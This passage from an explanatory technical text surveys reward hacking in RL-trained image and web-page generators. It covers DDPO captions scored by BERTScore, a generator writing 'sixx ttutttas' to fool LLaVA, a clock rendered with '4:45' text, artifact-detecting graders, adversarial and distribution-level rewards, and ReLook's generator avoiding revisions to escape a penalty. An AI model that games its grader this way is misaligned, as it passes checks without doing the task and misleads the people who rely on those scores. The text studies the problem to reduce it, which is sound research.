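In the main experiment, LLaVA received each picture with the question "what is happening in this image?" and wrote a short description. A separate program then computed the reward by measuring how similar the description was to the prompt that had produced the picture.

The similarity measure came from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*. A language model turns every token in the two sentences into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program compares these lists and gives each pair of tokens a similarity, with 1 as the maximum. For each token in the prompt, it finds the most similar token in the caption, then takes the average:

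recall = (1 / number of prompt tokens) × Σ (similarity to the closest caption token)

Recall measures how much of the prompt the caption covers. Extra details in the caption don't lower the score, which is sensible because a correct picture of a bear will usually have a background that the prompt didn't mention.

The table shows how this might work for the prompt "a bear washing dishes". The similarities are invented for illustration.

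| Prompt word | Caption: "a bear washing dishes in a kitchen" | Caption: "a bear standing in a kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| bear | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| washing | 0.96 | 0.80 (closest word: "standing") |
| dishes | 0.97 | 0.82 (closest word: "kitchen") |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The better caption scores higher, but it could describe very different pictures. A crude sketch, a bear with five legs, or a bear whose plates melt into its paws might well get the same caption as a flawless picture, and would then earn the same 0.97. A good picture can also score too low. If the bear is washing dishes but LLaVA describes it only as standing in a kitchen, the picture gets 0.88.

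The gap between 0.97 and 0.88 looks small because raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that the average score for two random sentences becomes 0. If that average were 0.85, the two captions would score 0.8 and 0.2. Black and colleagues found that small changes in the average score could correspond to large differences in quality.

DDPO subtracts the prompt's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the narrow range does not weaken the training signal. The main difference is that DDPO keeps a running record of rewards for each prompt, while GRPO uses a single group of pictures. As with GRPO, dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify noise in the captions.

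### What the training changed

Each prompt paired one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. Stable Diffusion often failed to draw such scenes. During training, its pictures came to match the prompts much more closely, and the average reward rose for each activity.

The pictures improved even for some prompts at which the original generator had never succeeded, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there was no successful picture to reinforce. But the generator could learn about riding bikes from prompts with other animals and apply what it learned to dolphins.

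The improvement also carried over to animals and activities that were not in the training prompts. Examples include a capybara washing dishes, a parrot driving a car and a horse typing on a keyboard. On their project page, Black and colleagues add that the effect was much weaker for inanimate subjects, such as a tree riding a bike or an apple playing soccer.

The evidence for better prompt-following is the reward, which training was designed to raise, and some sample pictures. The pictures are persuasive, since anyone can see whether a bear is at a sink, but they are a small selection. The team also inspected each training run and took its samples from the last saved version before the pictures began to deteriorate. A person therefore still had to look at pictures to decide when training had gone too far, even though nobody labelled any for this experiment.

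Training also made nearly all of the pictures look more like cartoons or artwork, which nobody had asked for. The team's explanation is that a photograph of a bear washing dishes would be extremely rare in Stable Diffusion's original training data, while a drawing of one could easily appear in a children's book, so moving towards illustration was an easy way to get the content right. Simple outlines may also be easier for LLaVA to describe. In either case, the reward didn't prevent the change, because a caption that matches the prompt scores about the same for a cartoon as for a photograph.

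### Writing the answer into the picture

The team also trained the generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. It learned to write text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

This is the real counterpart of the painted "blue door" in the bicycle example. To draw exactly six turtles, the generator has to coordinate the whole picture, while a few letters take up only a small part of it. Once some pictures happened to contain marks that led LLaVA to mention the right number, they would have earned above-average rewards for the prompt, and training would have made such marks more common. The spelling did not need to be correct, as long as LLaVA's caption was correct.

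LLaVA was vulnerable because it processes images with a version of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the internet. Writing in such pictures is usually good evidence of what they show. For example, a tin labelled "tomato soup" probably contains tomato soup. Training on this data can therefore lead a model to treat a written word and the thing it names as signs of the same concept.

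Researchers had found this weakness in CLIP two years earlier. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes individual units in the network that "generalize across the literal and the iconic". One unit responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Black and colleagues call this a "typographic attack", citing Goh (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The attack on LLaVA, by contrast, was unplanned and emerged during training because it raised the reward.

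Training can go wrong even when the grader makes no mistakes. The program that measured file size was accurate, but the generator rewarded for large files eventually produced only noise, which is hard to compress. Black reports that on every task, the generator destroyed any meaningful content if training went on long enough. A more accurate grader might have prevented the turtle captions, but it would not have helped with file size, because that reward left out everything else people want from a picture.

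Black and colleagues had no general remedy. They mentioned the KL penalty, but cited earlier work suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping training early. They chose to stop training early, picking the point by eye.

In a separate experiment, they showed how a second scorer could help with that choice. They trained a later version of Stable Diffusion on four prompts, using ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences. They also tracked the LAION aesthetic score, which wasn't used in training. For "four wolves in the park", the only prompt with more than two animals, the aesthetic score began to drop before the generator had made 25,000 training pictures. They didn't consider the drop severe, but it was a sign that the generator was starting to exploit ImageReward. A second scorer can give this kind of warning only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. For example,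 another CLIP-based captioner might also have accepted "sixx ttutttas".

### Preferences from a stronger grader

A year later, researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University used a stronger vision-language model for more detailed grading. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4 Vision score pictures on how well they followed the prompt, how attractive they were, whether objects had the right shape, and whether the content was harmless. The model also explained each score in writing. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, contains 1.2 million preferences for 179,000 prompts.

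The team averaged the four scores to rank the pictures for each prompt, then trained a reward model called VP-Score on the rankings. On average across three existing datasets, it predicted human choices correctly about 70.5% of the time. Two of the best reward models trained on human choices, HPS v2 and PickScore, reached 71.3% and 70.4%. Both had an advantage because each was trained on data from one of the three datasets, and each ranked higher on that dataset than on the other two. VP-Score was trained only on GPT-4 Vision's judgements.

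When the team compared three vision-language models with human choices, GPT-4 Vision was the most accurate, at around 70%, and a newer version of LLaVA was far behind. GPT-4 Vision also did better when it scored each picture separately than when it ranked two pictures directly. *Pref-GRPO* argues that comparisons are more reliable than scores, but the two findings could both be right, because *Pref-GRPO* is about very similar pictures from the same generator, whose scores are often nearly equal.

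Wu and colleagues then used VP-Score to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 and asked three people to rank its pictures against those from generators trained with other reward models. The VP-Score generator's pictures won or tied more than half the time against every rival. However, a method that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 40% would also meet that standard, even though it loses more often than it wins. The researchers had also used each reward model to pick the best three of 64 pictures from its own generator before the ranking, so the ranking partly measured how well the reward model picks pictures. The results suggest only that GPT-4 Vision's preferences were roughly as useful as human ones for this purpose.

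The effect on safety was much larger. The team gave the trained generators prompts meant to produce unsafe images, and a separate detector flagged 4.4% of the pictures from the VP-Score generator, compared with 21.1% with HPS v2 and 22.3% with PickScore. This is probably because GPT-4 Vision had explicit instructions to score harmlessness, and human raters with the same instructions might have produced a similar result.

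### Fooling a grader without any training

Better models still wrote answers into their pictures. Models trained to produce vector drawings did this in 2026, and a system that involved no training had done it a few months earlier. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) left the generator's weights unchanged and used a grader to steer each picture during generation.

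The method starts with many noisy images for the same prompt. An unfinished image is too noisy to grade, so the program uses a *flow map*, a model that can jump from an early stage to a preview of the finished picture. A vision-language model grades the preview by answering a yes/no question, and the reward is:

reward = sigmoid(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No")

Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. The reward is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The program calculates which small changes to the unfinished image would raise the reward and applies them. It also periodically discards the images with the lowest rewards and copies those with the highest.

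On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the search raised the average score from 58.2% to 75.6%. A different vision-language model did the final grading, so the gain did not come only from exploiting the first one's mistakes, though the two may share some weaknesses. A simpler method, which generated 256 pictures per prompt with another fast model and kept those the grader scored highest, did slightly better on this benchmark, at 77.4%. The search was more useful for unusual requests, such as a bicycle with square wheels, where the original generator might never produce a correct picture to select.

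One such request was "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45". Image generators often get clock times wrong. The grader's question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search found a picture with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the grader gave it a high reward. The method could readily produce lettering, since the share of benchmark pictures with correctly written text had risen from 3.7% to 47.7%.

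Sabour and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One was to write a longer, more precise question that ruled out the known tricks. This worked when the question had to rule out only a few things. With four or more conditions, it became unreliable, and the search tended to get stuck on pictures that it could not improve with small changes.

The other approach was to split the question into simpler ones and add up the rewards. For the clock, they asked separately whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12. The grader had to run three times for each preview, but the team found this more robust. They report this from practical experience and give no success rates for either approach, but there are two good reasons to expect it. First, the text "4:45" is much weaker evidence about where the minute hand points than about what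 time the clock shows. Second, separate questions reward partial progress. If only the hour hand is right, the picture can earn about one point out of three, and moving the minute hand to 9 earns another. A single question about all three hands may get a "No" until everything is correct, which gives the search little guidance.

Splitting the question still requires someone to know in detail what a correct picture looks like. That is easy for a clock but much harder for "a cosy kitchen". The harm from a missed loophole also depends on how the developer uses the grader. A search that exploits a loophole spoils one picture, which the user can throw away. DDPO changes the generator's weights, so a learned trick can appear in every later picture of a similar kind.

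## How the choice of grader changes an image generator

The generator that wrote "sixx ttutttas" learned that trick by training with one grader, and it might have learned a different trick with another. The simplest test is to train the same generator several times and change only the grader, as Hong, Kao and colleagues did in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

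Their generator was Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It produces a picture token by token, much as a language model produces text, so it doesn't need DDPO's treatment of denoising steps. The team mainly used a version with 1 billion weights and repeated the experiments with one that has 7 billion. The training prompts were the same in every run.

### What the graders compute

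The first grader was HPS, or human preference score, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a prompt, and the fine-tuning adjusts that measure so that the pictures people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The score therefore reflects both the match to the prompt and how attractive people find the picture. PickScore works in much the same way.

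The second grader, Grounding DINO, is an object detector. It searches a picture for the objects named in the prompt, and the reward depends on whether it finds them. If the prompt is "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", a picture with a badly shaped toaster can still get the full reward as long as the detector recognises the toaster.

The third grader was ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The reward comes from the probabilities of its possible answers. In a fourth setting, the team combined HPS with the detector.

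### What the generator learned from each

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but the pictures became oversaturated and unrealistic. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes with the named objects in the centre. These pictures matched their prompts better but were less varied and less realistic. A large object on a plain background is easy to detect, so more complicated scenes earned no extra reward.

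Pictures from all four settings contained what the researchers call structural artifacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

The team also tracked scores that each run did not use as its reward. Most of the improvement was in scores that resembled the reward. Training on HPS raised the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the scores for including the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of technical image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, including the one trained on HPS. Both scores come from human choices between pictures, so some of what the generator learned must have been specific to HPS rather than part of general human taste. The HPS run's scores also began to collapse early, shortly after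 step 1,200 of about 3,000.

Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains across the scores, but the images were still oversaturated and distorted. A second grader helps when it penalises something the first does not. For example, the detector lowers the reward for a colourful picture with no toaster in it, which HPS might have scored highly. Neither grader reliably penalises distortions such as a toaster melted into the handbag.

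### A test with 202 pairs of pictures

To measure this weakness directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed by them. A grader earned 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the flawed picture higher. Guessing would average 0.5 points.

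| Grader | Accuracy | Preferred the clean picture | Preferred the flawed picture | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

ArtifactReward is the team's own grader. Of the other graders, ImageReward did best, and the aesthetic score did worse than guessing. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries, so the aesthetic score probably does tend to favour flawed pictures, at least in this collection.

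HPS and the detector have similar accuracy but would affect training differently. The detector gave equal scores to about seven pairs in ten and was usually right about the rest. Equal scores don't push training towards either picture, so the detector mostly fails to discourage distortion. HPS never gave equal scores, and it scored the flawed picture higher in nearly half the pairs.

One of the pairs shows why adding more graders may not help. For the handbag and toaster, HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gave both 0.9. The flawed picture would score higher however a developer weighted the three scores, unless only the detector counted.

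### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward is a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with a carefully chosen question. The team did not change the model's weights. The model receives a picture and a question about whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is calculated like the reward in the search for a clock showing 4:45, except that "no" is now the good answer:

ArtifactReward = 1 / (1 + e^(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

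A higher score means that the picture is more likely to be clean.

The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The team improved it with automatic prompt optimisation, using about 200 pictures labelled as clean or flawed. In each round, the program tries the current question on the labelled pictures and collects the mistakes. A language model examines some of these mistakes, suggests what is wrong with the wording and writes new versions. The program then scores every version by its log-likelihood:

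log-likelihood = y × log p_yes + (1 − y) × log(1 − p_yes)

Here y is 1 for a flawed picture and 0 for a clean one, and p_yes is rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1. For a flawed picture, a p_yes of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a p_yes of 0.1 contributes −2.30, so a confident mistake lowers the total far more than a correct answer does. The program keeps the best versions and starts another round. One final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

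The accuracy of 0.80 may be too high, because the program chose the question wording that worked best on the labelled pictures, and the paper does not describe a separate set for testing. The overestimate is probably slight, since a question of a few sentences is too short to encode 200 pictures. The effect on training is better evidence than this accuracy figure.

### More realism, less colour

The team trained Janus-Pro again with ArtifactReward added to each of the original rewards. They tested the retrained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table shows the scores for realism and aesthetic quality for both sizes of generator.

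| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |
| Detector | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.5170 | 0.5435 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.5550 | 0.5065 | 0.6295 | 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5060 | 0.5800 | 0.5975 |
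| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.5600 | 0.5095 | 0.6355 | 0.5840 |
| HPS + detector | 0.4805 | 0.5960 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.5765 | 0.5210 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller generator's realism from 0.4515 to 0.5760 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.6115 to 0.5470. The aesthetic score fell by a similar amount when the reward combined HPS with the detector, but rose slightly or hardly changed when HPS was not involved. The score therefore seems to have fallen mainly because the images lost the strong colours that HPS had encouraged and GPT-4o also rated highly.

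The results also depend on how good the generator was before training. Every reward made the small generator more realistic, despite the artifacts. Training on HPS lowered the larger generator's realism score from 0.5470 to 0.4745. The small generator probably had more real skill to gain than the larger one, enough to outweigh the damage from hacking.

Models gave all of these grades, as well as the grades on the other two benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, which uses two fine-tuned graders, ArtifactReward usually helped, but by less. The other measures whether a picture's content is faithful to reality. The small generator scored 0.764 on it before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four original rewards, so those rewards had almost no effect. With ArtifactReward added, it scored between 0.876 and 0.930. None of these graders supplied the training reward, so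 they are useful checks, but they can't establish how people would compare the trained generators.

### Updating the grader during training

ArtifactReward stays the same throughout training, so a generator could eventually learn to produce faults that the grader misses. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-GRPO (adversarial GRPO), which updates the grader as the generator changes.

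They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the grader and kept a collection of reference pictures, which a newer generator called Qwen-Image had made. They had noticed that PickScore gave many good reference pictures low scores. If the generator's pictures start to outscore the references on average, the program treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains part of the grader to tell the two kinds apart:

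loss = −average of log R(reference) − average of log(1 − R(generated))

R is the grader's score, here between 0 and 1. Training the grader lowers the loss by raising the scores of reference pictures and lowering those of generated ones. A generated picture with a score of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.69. If oversaturated colours were earning the generator high scores, the updated grader should give them lower scores. The generator then continues training against the updated grader.

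Twelve people compared Adv-GRPO's pictures with those from Flow-GRPO, which trains the same generator on a fixed grader, and preferred Adv-GRPO's for image quality in 70% of comparisons. The original PickScore gave the two methods almost equal scores, 22.78 and 22.82, compared with 21.70 before training, so Adv-GRPO produced better pictures with almost no loss in score. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO held its score down to 21.84. However, although people found Adv-GRPO's pictures more attractive than the untrained generator's, they still tended to rate their image quality lower, so updating the grader had not removed all of PickScore's bias.

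Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with DINO, a general image model unrelated to the Grounding DINO detector. They kept DINO's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on its output to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole picture and a random selection of small patches, so it can respond to local details. In comparisons of aesthetics, people preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original generator's 72.4% of the time. Image quality and prompt-following also improved. The accuracy of written text in the pictures rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure it.

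As with the chatbots that learned from GPT-4, these gains could have come from the grading or only from the introduction of a better model. To find out, the team fine-tuned the generator directly on the reference pictures. People preferred the version trained with the DINO reward to this one in over 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and image quality. So imitation did not match grading here, as it had in the chatbot experiments.

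The method still depends heavily on the references, because the grader learns to reward whatever sets them apart, including any peculiarities of Qwen-Image. The researchers also used this effect deliberately by switching to anime or science-fiction references, and the generator adopted those styles.

### Grading a whole set of pictures

All the graders described so far score one picture at a time, so a generator that draws nearly the same attractive lion every time can get top scores. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this loss of variety as a form of reward hacking.

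Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, graded sets of pictures instead. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in their averages and in how their numbers vary. With a single number per picture, the formula would be:

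distance = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the number is brightness, and real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose pictures all have a brightness of 5 matches the mean, but its distance from the real photographs is 0² + 2² = 4. Each picture is typical when judged alone, so you can detect that they are all alike only by comparing whole sets.

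FID normally requires about 50,000 pictures, which is too slow for training, and its single score for the whole set doesn't show which pictures helped. The team kept a pool of 5,000 generated pictures. The program swapped 50 of them for new pictures of the same subjects, calculated the FID of the altered pool and used the negative of the result as the reward for the 50 new pictures. If a swap brought the pool closer to real photographs than other swaps did, training made such pictures more likely. The program replaced the whole pool every ten steps to keep up with the generator.

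The researchers tested this on SiT, a generator that draws subjects from a fixed list, such as lions and hot-air balloons. Its FID, a score where lower is better, improved from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same generator on ImageReward worsened its FID to 34.26, and the pictures lost their variety and developed strange rainbow patterns. This happened even though ImageReward had been the best of the existing graders at spotting artifacts in the 202 pairs.

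Since FID was the training reward, the improvement should be checked with a different measure. A similar distance based on another image model also fell, from 230 to 165. The evidence on variety is less clear. Of two measures of how much of the variety in real photographs the generator reproduces, one fell slightly, from 0.753 to 0.726, and the other rose from 0.870 to 0.895. The method seems to make individual pictures look more realistic while preserving most of the variety.

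The method also needs real photographs sorted by subject, which are hard to supply for open-ended prompts. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) extends the idea to such prompts by keeping the ordinary reward and adding a penalty for changes in the overall mix of pictures the generator produces. The usual KL penalty restrains such changes only indirectly, through the denoising steps. The new method reached the same peak reward as training with a KL penalty, with up to 29% more diversity.

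A bonus for unusual pictures would be easy to exploit, because broken pictures are often unusual. *GARDO* (2025) avoids this by giving its bonus only to pictures that are both unusual and high in quality. It still relies on the grader to measure quality.

### How accurate vision graders are now

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the main types of grader on pairs of images where the better one was already known. GPT-4o was the most accurate on average. Small scoring models such as HPS and PickScore were better than open vision-language models at judging image quality and the match with the prompt, but worse at judging safety and bias. The team also trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on feedback from several graders and asked people to rank the results. These rankings broadly agreed with how the graders had done on the image pairs.

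The small scoring models have since fallen behind. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on pictures from much newer generators. The text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, and the table shows how often each grader agreed with the human choice. Guessing would give 50%.

| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
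| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

HPSv2 had agreed with people about 71% of the time on the older datasets that Wu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models do worse now because they learned from pictures by earlier generators. Hu's team also deliberately made the new test harder by having nine vision-language models judge every pair and removing those on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed. People agreed with one another on 95.3% of the final pairs, partly because the team had also removed pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference.

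GPT-4o's score of 60.3% weakens the evidence for ArtifactReward because GPT-4o graded the WISE benchmark. Large gains in realism are still informative if GPT-4o's errors are mostly random, but small differences in WISE scores are not.

GRPO compares pictures from the same generator, so a grader's accuracy on those pairs matters most for training. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. The other leading graders showed the same pattern. Taking a majority vote over nine answers from the same grader raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point and did not improve the Qwen models. This suggests that most of the errors are consistent biases, which training can exploit.

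A grader with these limits can still help choose among finished pictures. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight pictures from a generator called FLUX, the generator's score on another benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. Across several graders, those that were more accurate on the test tended to make better selections. But choosing from eight pictures gives a generator little opportunity to exploit a grader's mistakes, while reinforcement learning gives it thousands of training steps in which to do so.

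By August 2026, the best accuracy on the text-to-image pairs had hardly changed. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.5% for GPT-5.4. Their own grader, with only 9 billion parameters, reached 72.0%. It writes a rubric for each prompt, weights each criterion, scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on each one and compares the weighted totals. Before they trained it, the model scored about 66%.

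Kan and colleagues trained the grader partly with GRPO, and their version ignores any group of outputs whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05. This simple rule guards against the "illusory advantage" and would have prevented any update from the four bicycle pictures that scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The small grader's training also drew on human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example rubrics and scores, but it was given the human choice for each pair, and the team discarded any example whose scores contradicted that choice.

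## Web pages graded from screenshots

A vision-language model can grade a screenshot of a web page as it would any other picture, but the screenshot may not show whether the page works. A "Submit" button that does nothing can look identical to one that works. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write web pages using grades based on screenshots, and also tested whether the resulting code worked.

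### From page code to reward

The generator receives a request, such as a login form or a chessboard, and writes the code for the page. A browser runs the code and takes three screenshots, one when the page has loaded and two more at one-second intervals. The grader, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and the screenshots, and returns one visual score between 0 and 1. The screenshots can show movement, but not how the page responds to clicks or typing, because nobody interacts with it.

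reward = visual score × length factor

The length factor discourages repetitive output. It is 1 for outputs under 12,000 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 14,000 and stays at 0 for longer outputs. A page with a visual score of 0.8 and a length of 13,000 tokens therefore receives 0.4.

If any of the three screenshots is invalid, because the page failed to render or took too long, the reward is 0. The grader also reads the code, so without this rule it might give a good score to plausible code that doesn't produce a page. The rule had the most effect early in training, when only about 40% of outputs rendered. Suppose three of eight attempts render and score 0.3 each, while the other five get 0. The group's mean is about 0.11, so GRPO reinforces all three rendered pages, however plain they are. By the end of training, about 80% of outputs rendered. The team credits this increase to both the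 rule and an instruction in every prompt to write code that a browser can run.

### A penalty that discouraged revision

After writing a page, the generator can also output a marker that requests feedback. The grader then writes comments on the page, and the generator writes a new version. The team found that the new version sometimes scored lower than the old one, even when the comments were good.

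Their first remedy was to penalise any revision that scored worse than the version before it. The generator learned to ask for feedback less often, because it couldn't be penalised if it didn't revise. Suppose a revision is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.1, and the penalty subtracts a further 0.1 when the score falls. A revision then lowers the reward by 0.05 on average, so training favours stopping after the first draft. The team regarded the drop in feedback requests as reward hacking, since the penalty was supposed to produce better revisions.

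A rule called forced optimization replaced the penalty. The program accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise it discards the revision and makes the generator try again, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, revision ends and the program keeps the best version. A rollout's visual score is the average score of its accepted versions. If a first draft scores 0.4, a revision that scores 0.6 raises the average to 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 is rejected and leaves the average at 0.4. During training, the number of revisions rose and then settled at about two per page.

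The rule accepts any increase in grade, however small, and never grades the new version a second time, so it can accept a revision because of noise alone. Suppose ten revisions are exactly as good as the original and their grades differ only by chance. The original has a one in eleven chance of getting the highest grade, so the program will accept a revision that is no better ten times out of eleven. Grading each apparent improvement again would catch many of these mistakes.

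### Looks and function in the results

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three benchmarks. ArtifactsBench-Lite has 300 tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each page from 0 to 100. FullStack-Bench-Html and Web-Bench run test programs on the code and report the percentage of tasks passed. The team ran these two only without grader feedback, so the table's feedback rows have no separate figures for them.

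| Generator and training | ArtifactsBench-Lite | FullStack-Bench-Html | Web-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.59 | 65.00 | 3.00 |
| Qwen, visual reward only | 24.89 | 63.25 | 3.48 |
| Qwen, full method, no feedback during the test | 25.44 | 67.50 | 4.20 |
| Qwen, full method, feedback during the test | 27.88 | – | – |
| Llama, before training | 21.04 | 57.50 | 2.50 |
| Llama, visual reward only | 21.67 | 61.75 | 2.75 |
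| Llama, full method, no feedback during the test | 22.32 | 63.75 | 2.90 |
| Llama, full method, feedback during the test | 23.08 | – | – |

With the visual reward alone, Qwen's visual score rose by 3.30 points, but its success on FullStack-Bench-Html fell by 1.75. A reward based on screenshots could well have this effect, because code for what happens after a click does little to increase it.

But the fall is too small to establish much. The HTML scores in *FullStack Bench* (2024) differ by multiples of 0.625 points, which suggests that the test has about 160 problems, so the fall amounts to about three problems. With that many problems, a score near 65% has a standard error of almost four points. Llama's score on the same test rose by 4.25 points with the visual reward alone, and Qwen's score on Web-Bench rose slightly.

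The full method brought Qwen to 67.50, about seven problems above the version with only the visual reward. Some of this gain may come from the test procedure, since the fully trained model could edit its code up to three times before submitting. On Web-Bench, which has 1,000 tasks, the rise from 3.00 to 4.20 is about a dozen more tasks solved.

The team also had five people compare pages from the trained and untrained Qwen models on 100 tasks, without knowing which model made which page. They ran the pages in a browser, and the majority decided which was better. They judged the trained model's page better in 50 cases, equal in 30 and worse in 20. A split this uneven would be very rare if people had no preference. This is the best independent check in the paper, because the judges could use the pages as well as look at them. However, the comparison didn't include the model trained on the visual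 reward alone, so it can't show whether learning to revise affected people's judgments.

### How much the revision rule contributed

For Qwen on ArtifactsBench-Lite, the visual reward added 3.30 points, the rule for invalid screenshots 0.95 and forced optimization 2.04. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' statement that forced optimization "has the largest impact" of the method's three parts. The comparison has no separate step for letting the generator ask for feedback, so one of the two smaller gains must include the effect of the feedback.

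The final score of 27.88 also depends on the grader, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, commenting on the generator's drafts during the test. The grader has about ten times as many weights as the generator. Without its comments, the score was 25.44, only 0.55 above the version trained on the visual reward alone. Most of the benefit of revision on this benchmark therefore came from a larger model's advice during the test rather than from a skill the small model had learned. The advice also increased the average request time from 18 seconds to 123 seconds.

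### Agreement with people

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as a separate final grader is a sensible precaution, but both graders receive the same kind of evidence, so both could miss a button that does nothing.

Li and colleagues cite over 90% agreement with human experts as evidence that the graders are reliable, and they apply this figure to both models. The figure comes from *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same two first authors. In that study, engineers scored pages that six models had written for each of 280 requests. The six pages for each request form 15 pairs, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the grader and the engineers preferred the same page.

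Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.95% with the code and several screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the grader that supplied ReLook's training reward, reached 71.34% with the same inputs, 68.08% with one screenshot, and 72.41% with none. A second table in the paper gives 61.80% for Qwen with no screenshots, so it is unclear whether screenshots helped this grader.

*ReLook* also describes the human study differently, reporting 200 tasks and over 90% agreement for both graders. Even the correct figure for Gemini may be too high for this purpose, because it comes from comparisons between six different models, and image graders do worse when both images come from the same generator.

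Gemini's agreement fell to 74.94% when it received screenshots without the code. The code can reveal that a button has no instructions attached, which a screenshot can't show. *ArtifactsBench* warns that screenshots at fixed intervals may still miss faults in long interactions, such as games or multi-step forms.

### Games that only looked playable

*CogEvol* (2026), from a company of the same name and Tsinghua University, reports a much larger conflict between looks and function in an experiment with models that write teaching materials, including interactive pages and games. The original reward came from vision-language models that judged each page's appearance and content from still images.

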